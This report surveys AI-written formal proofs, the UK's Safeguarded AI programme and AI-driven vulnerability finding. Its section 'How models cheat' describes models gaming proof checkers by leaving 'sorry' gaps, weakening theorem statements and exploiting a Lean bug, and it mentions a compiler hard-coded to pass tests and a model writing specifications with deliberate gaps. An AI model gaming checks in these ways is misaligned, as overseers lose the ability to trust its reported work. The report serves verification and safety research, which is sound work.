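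Some projects let AI write the specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, decide what it should do, write specifications and prove them, with almost no human work. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found genuine bugs in a drone autopilot. This is a good way to find bugs, because a person can confirm each one. It gives less assurance about code where the agents find no bugs, since they may have proved only what was easy.

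### A verified compression library

The most closely examined AI-written proof of practical software comes from lean-zip, a project by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. In February 2026 Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data, into Lean. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, checked that it passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. Claude had no special training for proofs. A fourth stage, an optimized version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was unfinished when de Moura described the project at the end of February.

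The central theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, at every compression level. Its first version covered only inputs smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). De Moura called the limit a by-product of how the AI had built its proof, while *Why Lean?* (2026) describes it as a deliberate guard against small files that expand to an enormous size. By June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) showed a version in which the caller sets the limit.

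Proving that decompression recovers the original data is a weak guarantee on its own, because a "compressor" that left the data unchanged would pass. The project therefore also proved many facts about the program's parts, including that no code word in the compression table is the beginning of another, which lets the decompressor tell where each symbol ends. The round-trip theorem does not cover how small the files become or how fast the program runs.

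Work on the library ran from 19 February to 22 April 2026 and took about 660 AI sessions, which produced about 653 accepted changes. By then the specifications and proofs came to 20,606 lines in 42 files, although Pant gives 32,000 lines of proof. Pant's figure of about a week fits these dates if it refers to the main theorem, which de Moura reported nine days after the start.

Proving took far more sessions than programming. Claude wrote the decompressor in four sessions and needed 25 to prove it correct, and the compressor and the full round trip took about 80 more. *Why Lean?* estimates that proving takes 6 to 20 times as much effort as writing the code. The ratio for seL4 was also high, but AI sessions are much cheaper than years of specialists' work. De Moura describes the human guidance as minimal but doesn't say how many hours it took. But Morrison is a core developer of Lean, and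 according to *Why Lean?* the human expert chose what to prove and diagnosed the deeper failures. A team without such an expert might do considerably worse.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher then attacked the library with another Claude agent. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up, and left it running. Sixteen programs fed the library 105 million random and malformed inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code.

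They did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This code used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit integer cannot exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind, and this one affected every version of Lean up to that time. Lean-zip's proofs had assumed that the runtime was sound. As with CompCert, the errors were in the code around the verified part.

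### Falling costs in other projects

A more complex project was the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker decides which parts of a program may read or change a piece of data at a given moment, and a mistake in its rules could let a faulty contract through. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore described the checker in Lean and verified it with Claude's help. The 39,000-line result took him 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about calls between functions took two days.

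The saving is larger on small projects. *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on the blog ImperialViolet, describes a decompressor for the Zstandard compression format, which decodes data using a carefully built table. The author stated a theorem covering the table's size and every possible move between its entries, the kind of assumption that programmers usually leave in a comment. Several AI models proved it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20-a-month subscription. They also had to rewrite the author's code in a style that suits proofs, and the finished decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one.

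In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), de Moura describes how ten agents built a small programming language over a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. He did not write or edit any of the code, but he chose the project and knows Lean better than almost anyone. A new language designed alongside its proofs is also easier to verify than an existing one that people already use.

### How models cheat

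Training on a checker's verdicts rewards any proof the checker accepts, including a fake one. The simplest trick is to leave a gap, using Lean's "sorry" placeholder for unfinished proofs or Verus's command for assuming something without proving it. Checkers can reject files that use these commands, but only if the right settings are on. The wrong settings had already let through the error in Signal's encryption component.

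Models also change the statement they are asked to prove. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against a model replacing what a program must guarantee with "true", which every program satisfies. *QED* (2026), on a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems, reports that models sometimes made subtler changes by altering a quantifier (such as "for every" to "for some"), adding an assumption, or proving a special case while presenting it as the original theorem. If the proof of the altered statement is valid, a checker will accept it, and only a comparison with the original will reveal the change.

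A model can also exploit a bug in the software. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found that, under certain conditions, one command in Lean 4.9.0 failed to mark an unfinished proof as unfinished, so its files compiled without being valid proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which recounts the case, argues that successful compilation is not enough and that developers should audit proofs at the level of the kernel. The episode is small but worrying for a defence against powerful AI, because nobody had set out to attack Lean and a fairly small model found the flaw because training rewarded it.

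Serbanuta and colleagues checked their agents' proofs thoroughly. The agents could fill in only the proof, and the system compared the rest of the file with the original byte by byte. It then had Lean list every axiom the proof depends on, which exposes hidden gaps, and allowed only Lean's three standard ones. Finally, it checked each proof again in a fresh copy of the project. The limit on axioms also excludes a shortcut called "native_decide", which relies on Lean's compiler being correct as well as its kernel. In one large AI-written project to verify Ethereum's instructions, 27 files used the shortcut against the project's own rules.

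Independent checkers are needed to catch bugs in the kernel itself. Lean's developers run a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, and they compare the results of kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean.

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true only if nobody tampers with the statement being proved. Checks that compare the theorem with an agreed original cannot help if the AI wrote the original. *Why Lean?* warns that a manipulated model could write a specification with a deliberate gap and then give a valid proof of it. The remedy is for people to read the specifications. *Why Lean?* cites a claim that reviewers who trust Lean and its mathematical library can skip 95% to 99% of a proof project. If that held for lean-zip, someone would still have to read 200 to 1,000 lines carefully.

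### From small programs to large systems

The programs in *VeriContest* have at most 334 lines, and each reads an input, calculates an answer and stops. An operating system runs many tasks at once, responds to hardware and keeps running, and its parts share data that any of them may corrupt. We therefore can't infer from a model's success on separate short programs how it would handle a large one whose parts depend on each other. Such dependence was one reason why seL4 took so much effort to verify.

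Lean-zip is larger, but it splits into layers, each with its own proof. De Moura notes that zlib is simpler than a database because it processes data in sequence and has a clean written standard. In February 2026 he gave a harder example, a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents had written in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but AI could not yet prove it correct. It also contained hard-coded values chosen to pass its tests, a form of cheating that a proof against a good specification would expose.

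Proofs also take work to maintain. Some of lean-zip's proofs used a tactic that can break when Lean's library changes, and replacing about 129 uses of it took 30 separate changes. ImperialViolet suggests that cheap AI could rewrite broken proofs, but also that in larger systems the effort may grow too fast for current models to keep up.

The speed of the proof software is also a limit. A verifier works through a program statement by statement, generating claims to prove. In Lean's standard framework, the time this takes grows faster than the program's length. Andres Erbsen, a verification specialist at Google, demonstrated this with a program that only repeats an addition and a subtraction. Lean's developers have built a new framework, SymM, that kept the time proportional to length for up to 1,000 repetitions. They say verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without it.

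None of this rules out large verified systems soon. In the October 2026 run, the hardest problems cost only about three times as much as the easiest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model on its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 longest. The difficulty of short programs no longer limits AI provers. But the evidence for larger programs comes from a few projects, mostly led by experts in the proof assistant, on software that they chose.

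## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, from its 2024 plan to its change of course

Safeguarded AI is a British government programme that funds research into safety guarantees for AI in the physical world. Critics dispute whether such guarantees are possible. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme and, like DARPA, appoints a director for a fixed term to lead each of its programmes. The director of Safeguarded AI was Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework. The programme had a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027.

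### The gatekeeper, step by step

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) built the plan around a gatekeeper, a checking system that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid safety guarantee. He shared the doubts about testing raised in the framework, and added that customers can write programs that call a model repeatedly in ways no tester has tried. He wanted instead a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability that things become unsafe is at most p.

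One of his example tasks was balancing an electricity grid, where an AI would decide from minute to minute how much power each station should supply. AI models would first help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies and how lines fail. Teams of people would audit this model because every later guarantee depends on it, so it has to be readable as well as precise enough for proofs.

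The engineers would also write specifications. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under this rule, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway doesn't count against the AI, even if the AI could have prevented it. The engineers therefore need a separate requirement that the AI does its job well.

Developers would then train a copy of a frontier model into a controller that is easy to verify. During training, the verifier could block unsafe actions before the controller tries them and supply examples of situations in which the controller breaks the specification. Another AI would search for a proof that the finished controller stays within the permitted risk, and would deliver the proof as a certificate that a simple, formally verified program can check.

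Once the controller was running, a monitor would compare incoming data with the assumptions behind the proof. If the data stopped matching the assumptions, a backup controller would take over. It would run the grid less efficiently but be safe in a wider range of situations.

Dalrymple loosened the standard of proof during 2024. His revised plan also accepted methods whose risk estimates approach the right answer with more computation, provided that developers search for worst cases too. Such a method may never show how far its current estimate is from the right answer. These methods reach grade 7 on the framework's scale of verifiers, one grade below what the framework counts as a strong guarantee.

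### What the programme was supposed to demonstrate

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at something sceptics say.

| Technical area | What sceptics say | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can model systems such as power grids and epidemics |
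| Machine learning | Provably safe AI would cost too much to compete | A trained controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and has verified limits on its risk |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organization that runs one in production |

By the end, he wanted AI tools to be both better and more robust than existing methods in at least one narrow field where their full use would be worth billions of pounds. Besides grid balancing, he suggested supply chains, clinical trials and 5G network management.

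He required fields that scientists already understood well and could measure in enough detail, and in which small errors in the starting data would not swamp the predictions. A power grid meets these conditions, but the effect of a new virus on the human body meets none of them. By choosing fields this way, he in effect conceded much of what Andrew Dickson said in his essay about the limits of verification. Success with a power grid would have refuted the claim that no physical system can have a useful guarantee, but it would have been little evidence that such guarantees are possible against engineered pandemics.

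Dalrymple also worried about what would happen if the programme succeeded, because a method for building AI that provably obeys any specification would serve whoever writes the specification. He therefore wanted a single British institution to do the machine-learning work, with excellent security and a board to decide what to publish. Social scientists would work separately on ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks.

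### The hoped-for consensus

Dalrymple wanted the demonstrations to persuade scientists around the world that it was feasible to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. He thought this had to be possible within 15 years, and had to earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime, so that governments and companies could rationally agree to it.

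He supported this with a simple game theory model. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two powers each score 4 if both keep their AI behind gatekeepers and 2 if both race ahead without them. A power that holds back while the other races scores 0. If racing alone scores 5, each power does better by racing, whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone scores only 3, neither power gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, which is a stag hunt.

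In Dalrymple's model, whether people see cooperation as worthwhile depends on how long they expect the gatekeeper path to take and how much they expect to earn in the meantime. His illustrative estimate was that people in 2024 expected it to take 30 years and earn 3% of the value of unconstrained AI, which makes cooperation undesirable in the model. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, enough to create a stag hunt, in which cooperating is worthwhile if others do too. He estimated the true figures at 10 years and 20%. Most of the programme's effect on AI risk was therefore supposed to come from changing what people believed.

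Even in a stag hunt, a power that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. In the example, it scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A perfect demonstration would therefore have made an agreement possible but would not have been enough to bring one about, because each side would still have needed a reason to trust the other. The plan also assumed that powerful AI would not already be available to anyone who wanted to use it without a gatekeeper.

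### Cancelling the machine-learning phase

ARIA planned its largest grant, £18 million, for the machine-learning work. It first paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. It then invited anyone to compete, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed to stop it. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's November interview with Dalrymple, explains the decision. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the skills he had wanted a special team to develop would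 soon exist without it.

He was right about proof writing. Within a year, general-purpose models could cheaply write proofs for short programs, and ARIA would have spent much of its £18 million catching up with products already on the market.

As part of the cancelled work, the team was also going to train controllers that perform well and are easy to verify, which better proof-writing alone doesn't produce. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models good at programming and mathematics, but much less reason to make a grid controller whose neural network a verifier can handle. Dalrymple's argument that the market would provide is therefore weaker for this part of the plan.

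The decision also reversed ARIA's expectation that the machine-learning team would keep much of its research private. ARIA now plans to release its toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that frontier AI companies will train their models on it. He calls this a win for both sides, since the tools become more valuable as models get better at using them. A programme that began by trying to keep the most powerful AI behind gatekeepers is now helping to make that AI more capable, though at a skill that suits defenders.

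### From gatekeepers to resilience

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications, in which AI would have controlled real physical systems. ARIA explained on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. This would have mattered most if developers had kept dangerous models from the public, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that they might do so.

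Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, had succeeded Dalrymple as its director by May 2026. That month she added, in a second thesis also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. She moved the £18 million to tooling and changed the programme's aim to societal resilience, or making the systems people depend on harder to attack or break. Cybersecurity came first because the need was urgent and HACMS had already shown that verification could work there.

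The new aim is close to Buterin's d/acc, since a water company that installs a verified component is safer whatever other people do. The change also avoids much of the dispute about modelling the physical world. But ARIA gave up the larger promise, because hardened computers don't prevent an AI from causing harm by other means, such as manipulating people.

### The new toolkit

The toolkit keeps the four parts of the original scaffolding but has a wider purpose. Ammann wants large numbers of AI agents to use it to produce verified software, hardware designs and scientific models, with people supervising.

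The theoretical part concerns modelling languages. A power grid combines software, continuous physics, random weather and perhaps a neural network, and engineers describe each of these in a different mathematical language. ARIA's researchers are looking for a common foundation for expressing and combining all of these descriptions. They rely on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together, because circuits, program structures and many kinds of model can all be treated as diagrams with rules for joining them. Ammann's most ambitious comparison for this foundation is the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of the database language SQL.

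ARIA notes that existing proof assistants were made for people editing text files. For the proof infrastructure, its researchers want a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Adding a theorem would not require rechecking everything else. Each AI agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different approaches at once, and the database would record the approaches that failed.

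The database would also store certificates for physical systems. If friction of strength c is added to Omohundro's example of a weight on a spring, the equation of motion becomes m·x″ = −k·x − c·x′, and the energy E = ½m(x′)² + ½kx² changes at the rate E′ = −c(x′)². This rate is never positive, so the energy never rises and the weight can never swing further out than its initial energy allows. Engineers call a function that behaves like this a Lyapunov function. This one takes two lines to check, but finding one for a complicated machine may be very hard. ARIA's approach is to train a neural network to act as the function and have a small trusted program check it. That check is much harder than the one in the example, because the program has to confirm that the network's value never rises in any state the machine might reach.

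The part that deals with people matters more as machines write more of the proofs, because trust then depends on specifications and assumptions that somebody has to read. Ammann wants interfaces that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that help experts state the requirements they take for granted. Experts had approved incomplete specifications for *VeriContest*, which shows that such help is needed.

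For the last part, governance, ARIA funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how verification can serve the public. They have to consider whose view of acceptable risk a specification should express, and how to combine the views of people who disagree. Ammann says, as Dickson had two years earlier, that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system the vendor actually runs. A vendor may also want to keep its design secret. Ammann says cryptographic techniques could help with both problems but need further work.

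### A verified firewall

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the toolkit was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals along dedicated wires, but many of these signals now travel over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The firewall would secure a connection between two fixed points.

This is a good choice for a first project. The central requirement is something like "no message gets through unless the authorized partner sent it", which is close to what the HACMS researchers had proved about their quadcopter. The proof would need a model of the network and the attacker but not of the power grid. An operator could also put the device in front of existing equipment, which may be decades old and impossible to verify, without replacing it.

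A firewall would leave other ways in. An attacker who takes over the computer at the far end can send messages that pass every check, as HACMS also found with authorized users. An engineer's infected laptop, plugged in behind the firewall, bypasses it.

When Ammann invited proposals in 2026, in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the firewall was optional. Her list of possible targets included operating systems, browsers, compilers, the software that trains and runs AI models, proof checkers, and components that protect network boundaries. Including proof checkers is sensible because a flaw in a widely used one would undermine every proof that relies on it.

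### Projects, calls and results

The table shows the outcomes of the calls. It combines ARIA's figures with notices including Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* and an entry on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site.

| Call | Money on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of modelling languages | up to £3.5m in the first year | 22 projects, of which 7 had closed by August 2026 |
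| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams expected, with a review after 12 months |
| Governance | £3.4m | 6 teams |
| Applications, first phase | not stated | 9 teams; second phase dropped |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18m | cancelled |
| Cybersecurity, May to July 2026 | £20m | 8 projects with £22m |
| Cybersecurity, rolling from September 2026 | £2.5m to £3.5m per team | decisions due 30 November 2026 |

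Most of the theory projects are in mathematics. ARIA asked the researchers to jointly write a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham on certificates for systems that behave randomly. ARIA lists seven of the 22 projects as closed, which may only mean that they finished on schedule.

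The first applications teams started in 2025, two of them led by Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). In the best-documented project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies on tools. This work is useful preparation for a guarantee but does not yet provide one. In early December 2026 the programme's web page listed no finished system with a proof.

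The cybersecurity projects are more likely to produce one soon. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. Under the call's rules, "blue teams" build important software components and prove their main security properties, working in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their ambitions as AI improves. A separate red team then attacks what they have built.

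HACMS had also used a red team, but its attackers were people. The 2026 call offered £2 million to £3 million for a red team that would use AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. If that team is good, its results will be better evidence about defence against AI than HACMS could provide. They will also show whether attackers succeed mainly through gaps in the specifications, the unverified code around a component, or the trusted base.

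The rolling call that opened in September 2026 had its first deadline on 31 October, with further batches every quarter. ARIA expected to fund only a small number of projects through the call and reserved the right to choose none.

### Changes at the top

Dalrymple ran the programme for almost three years before he handed it to Ammann in spring 2026 and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presented the handover as an example of how fixed terms are supposed to work. The programme's web page still named Ammann as director in mid-October, but by early December its team list included no director, and there was no explanation on the page.

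Kathleen Fisher, who had run HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Her arrival fits the turn to cybersecurity but did not cause it, since Dalrymple was proposing the firewall before she started. In September ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned because of his job at the AI company Anthropic. TNW's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that he would stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and that questions remained about how ARIA had handled the conflict of interest.

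### Cheaper tools and less time

Dalrymple changed course because of AI progress. It made proofs much easier to find and brought forward the date by which an international agreement was needed, but it did not make that agreement any quicker to reach. This was a serious problem for a plan that allowed 10 to 15 years for the gatekeeper path, because most of that time was for persuading people and building systems they would accept.

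The modelling languages and specification work from ARIA's first two years are still needed, and AI companies are less likely to supply them than the rest of the programme. ARIA also noticed early that its forecasts were wrong, and it stopped the £18 million competition before choosing a winner.

The more serious loss is that the programme did not test whether guaranteed safe AI works on physical systems. It was the best-funded attempt to find out, but ARIA stopped that work after the preparatory phase. The question Dickson and Omohundro dispute is therefore about as open as it was in 2024. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices when the tools are ready, but the programme has little time left for this.

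The reasoning for ending the machine-learning phase could also apply to the toolkit. In 2025 and 2026, models made most of their progress on proofs with Lean, Dafny and ordinary text files, so ARIA's new database will have to be much better than tools that people already use and AI companies already train on. It has the best chance of this with very large systems, where Lean's framework slows down badly, and with physical models, which have no established common language.

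Ammann is also uncertain whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030. Proof checkers let people use AI without trusting it blindly, but an AI that writes specifications or reports on its own progress has to be reasonably honest to be useful. If models stop being steerable, ARIA could lose much of the help it is counting on when the defences matter most.

A cybersecurity team that started in October 2026 would have time for about eight sprints before the programme ends. In May, Ammann had not decided whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

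## Whether proofs favour defenders now that AI finds software flaws

In April 2026, a month before ARIA announced its turn to cybersecurity, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model withheld from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. The organizations maintain software that much of the internet depends on, and Anthropic wanted them to fix it before attackers had similar models. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

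The change was sudden. An older Anthropic model helped Mozilla fix 22 security bugs in one release of Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos found 271 two releases later. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts a total of 423 security bugs fixed in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

The same skill is useful for attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, four models on general release had also finished it by July, as had Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anybody can run on their own computers. On this test, withholding Mythos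 gave defenders a head start of about three months.

Defenders disagree about how to use such a head start. Some want to spend more than attackers on looking for flaws, some expect to find and patch them all, and others want to prove that whole classes of flaw are absent.

### Outspending attackers

AISI gave the models 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for each attempt, which cost $12,500 with Mythos. The models kept getting further as the budget grew. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) concluded that defenders have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. He compared this to cryptocurrency mining, where success depends on how much computation the miner pays for. If he is right, the price of security depends on how much an exploit is worth to an attacker, and cheaper AI doesn't help defenders because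 it is cheaper for attackers too.

The AISI test doesn't fully support this conclusion. AISI designed a network that an attacker could take over, so there was always something to find with a bigger budget. A carefully maintained program might have no flaws left.

A spending race would also favour the rich. Buterin finds this prospect bleak because people would have to rely on a few large organizations for their security. Breunig suggests that companies using the same open-source library could share the cost of searching it for flaws, but he notes that a popular library is also worth more to attackers.

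### Finding and patching every flaw

Mozilla thinks that defenders can win outright. Attackers used to be able to spend months finding one bug that automated tools had missed. They are losing this advantage, because Mythos has now found every kind of flaw in Firefox that people can find. It also hasn't found any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders will eventually be able to find them all. However, it warns that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, in which case bugs may grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

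The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. Mozilla can do this because it has a paid team and a browser that updates itself, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. By 22 May, their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

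Anthropic expected many more patches, since most of the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw remained. It also extended the project to about 150 more organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that little had changed after almost five months. Of 26,153 findings, about a tenth had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 as fixed, still under 2% of the findings.

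Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's figures. He also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. Of five findings that Mythos reported in the widely used program curl, one was a real vulnerability. Somebody therefore has to judge each report before anyone writes a patch, and people who can do this are in short supply. Proofs avoid this bottleneck because a checker can accept them without human judgement, although people still have to judge the specification.

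### Twenty flaws

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and its defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If their chance of finding each flaw rises to 99%, their chance of finding all 20 rises to about 82%. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

A missed flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it. If attackers also have a 95% chance of finding each flaw, and their successes are independent of the defenders', the chance that they find at least one flaw the defenders missed is

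1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 62%.

But attackers who use the same model in the same way as defenders will tend to miss the same flaws. If they missed exactly the same ones, they would find nothing that the defenders had not already fixed. Mozilla's optimism therefore depends on defenders having models at least as good as the attackers' and searching at least as thoroughly.

Now suppose that 14 of the 20 flaws are memory errors, and that the defenders prove the program has no memory errors. They have to fix all 14 first, because a valid proof is impossible while any remains. The proof makes the defenders much safer, but it doesn't cover the other six flaws. The defenders' chance of finding all six is 74% if they have a 95% chance of finding each one, and 94% if they have a 99% chance.

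A proof also changes Breunig's calculation, because its cost depends on the program and not on how much attackers are willing to spend. Once the proof is done, attackers cannot undo it by buying more tokens. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified a cryptographic library already in use, without changing its code, in 11.4 hours and for $467. People had to supply the specifications of the library's public functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts. The $467 is less than 4% of the cost of a single Mythos attempt on the AISI network, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

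*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, starts from the same asymmetry. It argues that defenders who rely on patching will lose, because they must find every bug and attackers need only one. It calls for proofs of the parts that matter most, including memory isolation, access control and cryptography, and describes proving a system correct as "the last patch you need". That is true at most for the properties in the specification, and only until somebody changes the code.

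### A secure core and sandboxed edges

In *Vitalik*, an essay ChainCatcher published in translation in May, Buterin (2026) agrees with Mozilla that defenders will be better off once the world has adjusted to AI that finds bugs, but he expects the adjustment to be hard. He sees formal verification as a way to speed up a long trend towards safer software, to which memory-safe languages, sandboxing and better testing have also contributed.

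Buterin expects software to divide into insecure edges and a secure core, the small part of a computer system that controls everything else. If the core fails, the owner may lose their data and money, so he wants engineers to keep it as small as possible and use AI's extra productivity to make it safer. His candidates for the core are operating-system kernels, Ethereum, some hardware, and the systems that control internet-connected devices. The edges run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. He accepts that AI will fill them with hastily written code, and thinks buggy software is often better than none.

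For example, a photo viewer only needs to read one file and draw on one part of the screen. If a sandbox enforces those limits, a malicious photo that exploits a bug in the viewer can corrupt the display but cannot reach the owner's passwords. Only the sandbox code, which is much smaller than the viewer, has to be verified.

Amazon has built something similar for its cloud, where many customers' programs run on the same machines. According to Oracore's *Nitro’s split kernel turns isolation into math*, one large program used to keep customers apart while also handling device drivers and business features. Amazon moved the work of keeping customers apart into a separate component small enough to reason about formally. There is also an economic case for this arrangement. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, by a company in the verification business, says that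 formal verification isn't worth the money in most contexts but becomes attractive for infrastructure that many other systems rely on.

The division works less well when an edge program needs access to something valuable. An email program has to read its owner's email, so an attacker who takes it over can read the email too, however good the core is, and may find links for resetting the passwords of other accounts. Sandboxes limit how far an attack spreads, but for many people a few programs at the edge hold most of what they want to protect.

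### Goals that are simpler than the code

Buterin thinks formal verification suits systems whose goal is much simpler than their implementation. One of his examples is a STARK, a cryptographic proof that a computer ran a program correctly. The software that implements it is very complicated, but its main security property is short. If the verifier accepts the claim that program P turns input x into output y, then either P(x) = y or somebody has broken the hash function the STARK relies on. Programmers on the ArkLib project are trying to produce a fully verified implementation.

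His more ambitious example is evm-asm, a project led by Yoichi Hirai. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) is the program that Ethereum's computers use to run contracts. The project writes the EVM directly in the low-level instructions of RISC-V processors, which makes the code fast but very hard to read. It aims to prove in Lean that this version always gives the same results as another EVM written to be easy to read.

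A specification can be much simpler than the code it describes, as adding two EVM numbers shows. The specification is one line, that the result is (a + b) mod 2²⁵⁶. EVM numbers have 256 bits, so the code stores each as four 64-bit pieces, and it takes 30 instructions to add them, 13 of which deal with carries. When two pieces add up to 2⁶⁴ or more, the processor drops the excess, and the program detects this by checking whether the sum is smaller than one of the pieces. For every piece after the lowest, it also has to add the carry from the piece before, which can cause a second carry. That happens only if the two pieces add up to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a random test would reach this case about once in 10¹⁹ additions. Code that missed it would pass any ordinary set of random tests, but an attacker could choose numbers that trigger it.

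Buterin accepts that this method has a weak point, because ten provably equivalent versions of the EVM could all share a fatal flaw in the readable one. The project is also at an early stage, and in April 2026 the documentation for *evm.asm* warned against using it for anything of value. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes its author approving 200 to 600 changes a day on his phone in a café. He can do this because Lean checks the proofs, but nobody could read that many changes closely, so the theorem statements have to be right.

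Buterin also quotes a theorem about Signal's method for agreeing on a secret key. It relies on a standard problem called DDH. Someone publishes a number g and its powers gᵃ and gᵇ, along with a third value that is either gᵃᵇ or a random power of g, and the solver has to tell which. Cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer can do this much better than guessing. The theorem states that

advantage of any eavesdropper on Signal ≤ advantage of some DDH solver,

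where "advantage" measures how much better than guessing somebody does. The proof shows how to turn an eavesdropper who can distinguish Signal's key from a random one into a program that solves DDH. The theorem treats hash functions as ideal, and it covers only attackers who listen. The message-injection attacks that researchers found against Signal in 2026 involved sending messages, so this theorem would not have prevented them.

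Most of Firefox doesn't meet Buterin's criterion, since nobody can state in a few lines how a browser should display every web page. But some requirements for a browser are simple, such as never reading memory out of bounds. Mozilla uses the Rust language to rule out many such errors, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw.

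### Attackers can use provers too

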